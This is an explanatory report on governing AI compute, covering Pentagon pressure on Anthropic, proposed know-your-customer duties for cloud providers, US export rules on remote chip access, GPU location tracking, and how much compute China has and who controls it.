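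A priority order has to serve a defence need, and the government has to pay for anything it takes, so it couldn't easily use one just to punish a lab by leaving its chips idle. The Act also allows the president to allocate materials and facilities. To use this power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he has to find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. He might be able to make that case during a chip shortage.

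The government can also use the Act to make companies provide information. President Biden did this in a 2023 order that required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hegseth's threat in February was about Claude itself, and no official has publicly threatened to use the Act to take chips or cloud capacity from Anthropic. It's unclear whether the Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without limits was a product it didn't sell. The government could have answered that it wanted the existing model on different terms, since the two disputed restrictions were only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

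### Did the suppliers give the government more leverage?

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was potentially far more damaging than anything the government did to Anthropic directly. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic said the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly through lost customers. Losing Amazon's and Google's chips would have shut down most of Claude.

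But the government could use this leverage only if the suppliers cooperated, and they had good reasons not to. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in 2022, has a ceiling of $9 billion, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic's firm computing commitments were six times that at the end of 2025. This comparison understates how much military business Microsoft could lose, because it also sells the military a great deal of software, but its lawyers could advise that the law didn't require it to break with Anthropic.

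A ban with a real legal basis would have been much harder to ignore. When the United States tightened its export rules in November, Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments well beyond the countries affected. Nvidia also depends on the government for export licences, so officials could pressure it privately without naming Anthropic in any order.

Direct action against the lab worked better than pressure on its suppliers. The Commerce Department's June order took two models off the market without help from the cloud companies, while Hegseth's attempt to use the suppliers failed within a month. But the June order worked only because Anthropic obeyed it. If a lab refused to withdraw a model, the government might still need the owner of the chips to switch it off.

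## Proposals to make cloud firms and chipmakers enforce safety rules

A government may need help from the owners of large data centers to stop a lab that defies its orders, or to find one that officials have never heard of. Some researchers therefore want these owners to have a permanent legal duty to know who their biggest customers are, check roughly what those customers are doing, and cut them off if the government orders it. Cloud companies can already suspend customers under their contracts, but they have no general duty to look for dangerous AI projects. The United States has begun to impose similar duties, though mainly to keep computing power away from Chinese companies.

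### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea most fully. It argues that regulators rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and that these reports may become less reliable as the incentives to hide things grow. Compute providers, the companies that own and run large data centers, could give regulators a second source of information. Governments already use other industries this way, requiring banks to report suspicious payments and airlines to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

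As a "securer", the provider would protect model weights and other secrets with guards, locked buildings and network defences. Heim and colleagues think a good provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic hackers, but almost certainly not hackers working for a hostile government. They suggest stricter standards for any site that can train a frontier model.

A cloud provider acting as a "record keeper" would store information about who rented its machines and how much they used. It already has most of this for billing. If an AI system later caused an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained it. The provider would often release the records only under a warrant or similar legal demand, though a government might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

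A cloud provider acting as a "verifier" checks that customers are who they claim to be and that they use the machines as declared. For example, a lab might say it is training ten small models, none large enough to trigger a reporting rule. If 20,000 chips then work on a single job for two months, the provider asks for an explanation and may refer the case to the regulator.

As an "enforcer", the provider would refuse or withdraw computing power. It could demand proof that a lab had notified the government before a large run, slow a job down while officials investigated, or close the account. Providers can easily close an account, but Heim and colleagues say they can't currently stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

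### One training order, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a narrower scheme, which a new unit in the US Commerce Department would run. Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days.

The cloud company first establishes who the start-up is. It asks for proof of incorporation, a tax number and lists of directors and board members. It also needs the names, birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and of the people who ultimately own or control the business. It checks the answers against government registries. It also asks what the start-up will use the chips for and whether it will sublet any.

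It then works out whether the order is large enough for the full scheme to apply. Egan and Heim suggested starting with roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A convenient round number is 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. At the H100's peak speed, the start-up's order comes to

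20,000 chips × 1,979 trillion operations per second × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶.

The real total would be lower because chips spend some time waiting for data. At 40% of peak speed, it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶, still over the threshold, so the cloud company has to complete its checks before handing over the chips.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud company would report customers to the government only if they match a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they appear on an American sanctions list or the source of their money is unclear. If a start-up were funded by a shell company that wouldn't name its owners, the cloud company would have to tell the Commerce Department. Another possible warning sign is a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. That would flag a secretive newcomer, but also OpenAI whenever it planned a much bigger model.

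If officials find that the start-up has broken the rules, they can order the cloud company to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim see this as the great advantage of cloud computing over chip exports, since a government can't recall exported chips. But unless the order also covered the saved files, the start-up could take its half-trained model to another provider.

Some customers build up their use gradually, so Egan and Heim want warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If use is counted at the chips' peak speed, a customer that rented 5,000 H100s and kept extending the contract would trigger the first warning after 58 days and the second after 94, and cross the threshold after 117. If it hadn't passed the identity checks by then, it would lose access.

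A customer could also split its order among several clouds, much as people once split bank deposits to stay below the $10,000 that banks had to report. Splitting a training run is harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but providers would still need to compare customer lists to catch it. Competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance and a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

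The threshold would need frequent revision. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run in late 2023 would be less than a hundredth the size of the largest run three years later. The scheme would then cover many companies far from the frontier.

Providers might also ignore the rules. American banks largely ignored their reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Egan and Heim propose fines, spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations.

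### What a provider can see without reading the data

Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers can observe on privacy policies, published research and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
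| The cluster as a whole | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | Providers normally can't see it |

A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. The other signals help it tell training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and regularly exchanging data with each other, with little internet traffic, while a service such as ChatGPT constantly receives questions and sends answers over the internet.

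A cloud provider can't tell what a model is learning. A training run on virus genomes might look much like one on novels. The provider also can't see whether the lab carried out a safety test it had promised.

Even telling one kind of computing work from another is error-prone. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that commercial data centers are more varied, and that a 5% error rate may still be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, 20 of which are training runs that it should report. If its software is right 95% of the time, it finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. The provider would have to ask the flagged customers for explanations before reporting to the regulator.

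Confidential computing could help enforce some safety rules. It uses protected areas of a chip to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. Developers might extend it so that a lab could prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. But labs could also buy confidential computing only for privacy, and cloud providers would then know less about them than they do now.

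### From customer checks to export rules

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to fight cybercrime, and the reports on AI training came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked. He left his own order in place, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

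That rule would have had little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers. California's legislature tried to do this in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train a very large model and to be able to shut down their machines promptly. The governor vetoed the bill.

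The next federal attempt relied on export controls. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies and for data center companies that met security standards and limited where they put their chips. An American company with the widest authorisation would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies.

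In some data centers, different companies own the building, own the chips and control access to them. In its guidance on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told the owner of the chips to apply in these cases. At a site like Lake Mariner, that would have been the financing company, not the operator.

After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the controls on exporting model weights.

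Chinese companies could still rent chips they couldn't legally buy by using data centers abroad. American export law clearly covers shipping a chip, but much less clearly covers renting out time on one. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

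The administration has instead attached conditions to chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued the same month, allows some sales to China if the buyer runs strict know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

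The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went much further on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

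"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s.

The limit is less than a twentieth of the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. It applies to the chips available at one time, while Egan and Heim's limit applies to the operations a customer performs over months. Chips in different buildings are counted together if the sites share work over a network. A Malaysian cloud company that rented 500 H100s to a Chinese customer at each of two linked sites would therefore exceed the limit.

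Data centers that were already providing this much computing power had 90 days to get a licence, or they would "face future export restrictions". The government may not be able to stop a foreign data center from renting out the chips it has, but it can make it hard for that company to get more.

The way the rule was written has drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a Council on Foreign Relations fellow had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. Morrison Foerster also call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet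 Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia asked Congress on 30 November to give the rule a basis in statute.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.

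| Measure | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer rule (proposed January 2024) | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs | No known final rule |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Data center companies meet security and location conditions to get chips | Never enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips | Passed by the House; apparently not law |
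| Chip licensing rule (January 2026) | Buyers in China screen remote users | In force |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Data centers and exporters investigate customers | In force; open for comments until 19 January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would restrict chip sales and remote access | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Would require checks on where exported chips are | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |

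The measures now in force concern which company uses the chips and where it is based. If a French lab trained a dangerous model on 50,000 chips in Malaysia, the limit on remote access wouldn't apply. But the customer checks are close to those Egan and Heim proposed, so a later government could build a safety rule on them.

### Tracking the chips themselves

A know-your-customer rule doesn't help if the chips have disappeared from the data center that bought them. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address this problem. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible ways to track chips: inspections, statements from the companies that hold them, and signals from the chips themselves.

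The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to questions about it, but its own products support his account.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to be included in the defence package. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

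Nvidia has objected most strongly to a different proposal, building chips that can be switched off remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that hackers or hostile governments could find and use them. This concern is serious because a stolen shutdown code might stop hospitals' computers as well as smuggled chips. A remote switch would also give Nvidia, or any government that could give it orders, control over chips it had already sold. But the objection doesn't apply to a location check that can't turn anything off.

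Reber also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, fitted that description until recently. It is free, and customers could use it to monitor their GPUs' health and location. In early November, Nvidia made cloud companies in Southeast Asia join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The software monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than half as many as Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 alone.

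Fleet Intelligence uses data from the servers and the delay in their signals to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The general principle is simple. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the distance between them is at most

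200,000 km per second × 0.004 seconds ÷ 2 = 400 km.

A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key so that another chip can't answer for it.

A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Researchers at CSET, a Washington think tank, say the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait. A chip that doesn't respond may be smuggled, broken or in a warehouse. An inspector would have to go and check, and Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites.

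Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in a Malaysian data center, the chips are where they should be. A regulator interested in dangerous training runs would learn where large clusters are, but would still need the cloud company to identify the users.

### Does it help that so few companies own the chips?

The case for regulating through compute providers depends on there being few of them. Five American hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. Each provider can check many customers, most of whom use too little computing power to matter. Banks, by contrast, must monitor enormous numbers of small transactions. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Checks on a few dozen very large AI customers should cost far less.

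But there are also very few frontier labs, and a regulator could go directly to the well-known ones. Involving providers helps most when a lab is lying or the government doesn't know it exists. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a supplement to rules for developers.

Critics worry that these duties would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a neocloud that earns $500 million, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would cover only providers with very large clusters and customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. This addresses the concern about cost well, at least if governments keep the threshold high.

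A bigger danger is that governments may trust large American companies more than their competitors, as in the November export rule. Buyers in Malaysia and four other countries now need a licence for advanced chips, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files certain reports. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells servers there, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". A regulator that relied on five companies for most of its information might also hesitate to break them up.

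### Checking on a competitor

Under a know-your-customer scheme, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be checking on a competitor, Anthropic, whereas banks don't usually compete with the businesses whose payments they check. The cloud firms could ask Anthropic what a large order was for. They would also have a legal reason to study its electricity use and network traffic, which could reveal when it had started training its next model.

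Heim and colleagues reply that providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. But collecting data is different from being required to analyse it. The law could limit the damage by assigning the analysis to a separate compliance team that reported only to the regulator, and by banning any commercial use of what the team learned.

Cloud providers' power to cut off a rival is more worrying. Egan and Heim would let the government order a suspension, which would make it harder for Google to hurt Anthropic by inventing a safety problem. Heim and colleagues would also let providers write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative, much as Elon Musk says SpaceX could do to Anthropic.

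Leaving the decision to the government also has risks. A broad power to suspend a lab's computing could have given Hegseth the legal backing he lacked when he tried to make Anthropic's suppliers abandon the company. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments might overreach. A law could reduce this risk by allowing suspensions only for specific violations and giving the lab a quick hearing before a judge.

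### Labs that are their own provider

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI run mostly on chips that their parent companies own. At the end of 2025 they accounted for about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to the five leading developers, or 52%. A rule that covered only cloud customers would miss more than half of the five developers' computing power and give labs a reason to buy their own chips.

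Both papers discuss in-house computing, but Heim and colleagues take the firmer position that a company must not escape the rules by calling its work internal. Egan and Heim say only that covering in-house computing could be desirable, and that the president would probably have to grant additional authority for it.

Formally including these companies doesn't solve the main problem. The scheme was supposed to give regulators a source other than the developer, but Google would be checking itself. A regulator could send in outside auditors, or compare what a company reports with its suppliers' sales records. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold to Meta, and Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has shipped for Google. Regulators could use those records to find a large hidden cluster, but not to detect a dangerous training run in a declared one.

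### Customer privacy

Heim and colleagues think privacy is easier to protect here than in most surveillance schemes, because the customers are a small number of companies and data protection law mostly covers individuals. But Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and identity numbers of directors and owners. A cloud company that collected these details for every large customer would be an attractive target for hackers and foreign spies.

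Commercial secrets are probably the greater concern for labs. Heim and colleagues concede that detailed measurements from individual machines could expose something about a customer's data. A provider could reduce this risk by checking billing records first and looking more closely only when they didn't match what the customer had declared. It would catch fewer violations, but most customers would avoid the closer inspection.

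Customers who still objected could move to a cloud company in another country. The International Criminal Court has already decided to leave American suppliers, though because it feared sanctions rather than surveillance. A frontier lab would find it much harder to leave, since few foreign companies have enough chips, and most of those companies buy their chips from Nvidia. Egan and Heim expect this American advantage to weaken over time, and want the United States to agree on common checks with Europe and Japan before it does.

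## China: company-owned compute under state direction

The newest American rules on remote access apply mainly to Chinese companies, which have the largest supply of AI compute outside the United States. Private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own much of that compute. The Chinese government decides how many foreign chips they may import and pays for some of the country's data centers, but it doesn't run the main AI developers.

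### How much compute China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI notes that its "China" category doesn't mean government ownership. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to include both in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

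| Source of the chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The median estimate of China's total is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 14% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with a range of 9% to 24%. A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China's models need and reached about the same total. It attributed only 45,000 H100e to government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems, though the author was less confident in this figure than in any other.

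There is also an official number. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed, this equals

1,590,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 petaflops per H100 ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

The table's three rows for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. This total may match the officials' count partly by luck, since they may not have counted smuggled chips.

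Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, which is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. It starts with the almost 300,000 H100e of missing or diverted chips described in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimates how many chips China's grey-market sellers handle, since reselling them isn't illegal there. Trade records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

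Rented chips are the least certain part of China's compute. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents.

### Who owns it

Nobody publishes a breakdown of China's computing power by company. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, slightly more than its estimate for Meta. But many of the Chinese orders were for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. An H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, so 230,000 of them would equal about 34,000 H100 equivalents. H20s are more useful for running finished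 models than this figure suggests, because they have very fast memory.

ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI GPUs*. All Chinese customers combined bought less than $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States restricted it. ByteDance therefore probably spent much of the money on chips for data centers outside China.

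Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and a long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centers, about ten times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Huawei designs about 78% of China's domestic AI chips, according to ChinaTalk's figures. It also rents out computing power through its cloud, but there is no good estimate of how many chips it keeps for itself.

The state controls the three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Together they reported about 81,000 petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2024, roughly 11% of the 725,000 that the research firm IDC estimated for the whole country. State and private companies also supply each other. In September 2025, state television showed a China Unicom data center in Qinghai with nearly 23,000 Chinese chips, most of them from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head.

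Local governments have helped pay for many more data centers, often with private companies. There is no reliable total for what these governments own. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data center projects between 2021 and late 2025.

Companies now spend more than that in a year. The research firm Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The total excludes ByteDance, which isn't listed. Some of the listed companies, including the telecom companies, are state-controlled, so the total isn't purely private investment.

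### Guidance and customs checks in 2025

Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips for China to stay within American export limits. It first sold the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. After the Commerce Department restricted these in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20. In April 2025 the department began to require a licence for the H20. That summer it agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

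By then the Chinese government had begun to discourage companies from buying the H20. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China.

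The government published no ban, so it could change its mind without repealing anything, and companies had no written rule to contest. Customs checks gave the guidance more force. In October the Financial Times reported that officers were strictly checking chip shipments at major ports, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips and later to catch smuggled chips too.

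Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in China had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. American restrictions caused part of the fall, but after July 2025 Beijing would not let in Nvidia's H20 chip, even though Washington was willing to allow its export.

### Following an order for H200s

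The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, which matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed sales to about ten companies. Tencent was one of them and could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips.

If Tencent orders its full allowance of chips, Nvidia has to get the American licence, which comes with conditions on screening remote users and protecting American supply. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. They then pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff before they continue to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

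Tencent also needs approval for each purchase from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). If all ten companies had an allowance of 100,000, a total below 200,000 would be less than a fifth of what Washington had permitted. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026).

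About 10,000 of the chips had reached Tencent in mainland China by August, a tenth of its allowance and fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B two years earlier. Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the others in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending permission to enter the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so these chips had presumably cleared American controls.

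Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter and had no plans to send more, but she gave no reason. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of the stock in Hong Kong.

| Who can stop the order | How | What happened in 2026 |
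|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Refuse or withdraw the export licence | Licensed about ten companies |
| Nvidia | Decline to ship | Stopped shipping by mid-November |
| China's planning agency | Refuse to approve the purchase | Approved only limited numbers |
| Chinese customs | Hold the chips at the mainland border | Hundreds of thousands of chips stayed in Hong Kong |

Any of the four can block Tencent's order. Until November, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of chip exports, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). But he had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia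 H200 Exports to China*.

### Chips in state-funded data centers

The government can set stricter terms for data centers it helps fund. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had required new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

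Reuters also found that most data centers in China had received some state support, so a strict reading of the ban would cover a large part of the industry. The buyers named in reports on the 2026 H200 approvals are mostly large internet companies building for their own use, so the approvals don't show that Beijing has dropped the ban.

Some local governments also subsidize data centers that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut these data centers' electricity bills by up to half. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, and the subsidy partly makes up for this.

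### The national computing network and vouchers

In 2022 the government launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which steers new data centers towards eight regional hubs. Several of the hubs are in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. Many of these data centers have had trouble finding customers. In July 2025 Reuters reported that they were typically using only 20–30% of their capacity, and that officials were planning a national service to sell the rest. The officials wanted to connect public computing power across the country by 2028.

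A company in Shanghai could then place an order on one platform, which would find idle machines in a province such as Gansu and send the work there. The telecom companies would help run the network. This could work well for jobs that fit on a few chips and don't need an instant answer. It is much harder for a large training run, because ten clusters of 1,000 chips in different provinces can't do the work of one cluster of 10,000. The platform also has to support many types of chip, which need different software.

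City governments are offering vouchers that make the machines cheaper to rent, so that more of them are used. In December 2024, Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year of vouchers for training AI models. They cover up to half of a developer's computing contract, or 60% for a start-up, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. Shanghai followed in July 2025 with 600 million yuan of computing vouchers.

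Such a subsidy can keep a small developer in business, but it has little effect on the largest ones. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. That is 60 times Shenzhen's annual voucher budget.

China has idle data centers while its AI companies complain of a shortage. Local governments often built data centers in remote places, with small clusters of older or mixed chips, and some of the companies they worked with had little experience of AI. The shortage is of large, well-connected clusters of fast chips, so discounts on the idle data centers don't relieve it.

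### What Chinese developers train on

Most Chinese developers train on Nvidia's chips when they can get them. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, of which only two used Chinese chips for training. Yet Chinese chips made up 41% of the AI server chips shipped in China that year, so developers presumably use many of them to run finished models.

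DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The Financial Times later reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next big model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

State-owned developers have gone further in using Chinese chips. China Telecom says it trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on them in 2024. This shows that such training is possible, but not that it is as fast or as cheap as training on foreign chips. State control also gives China Telecom a stronger reason than DeepSeek has to accept a slower run.

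Supply is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Renting data centers abroad

Developers can avoid needing import and export permission from the two governments by using chips that stay in another country. ByteDance, for example, uses a large Oracle data center in Johor, Malaysia. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

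Signal delay does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using distant data centers for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspected it would. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, while engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and files. As one reader replied to ChinaTalk, Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. AsiaOne's report describes overseas rental as a crucial workaround for companies that train cutting-edge models.

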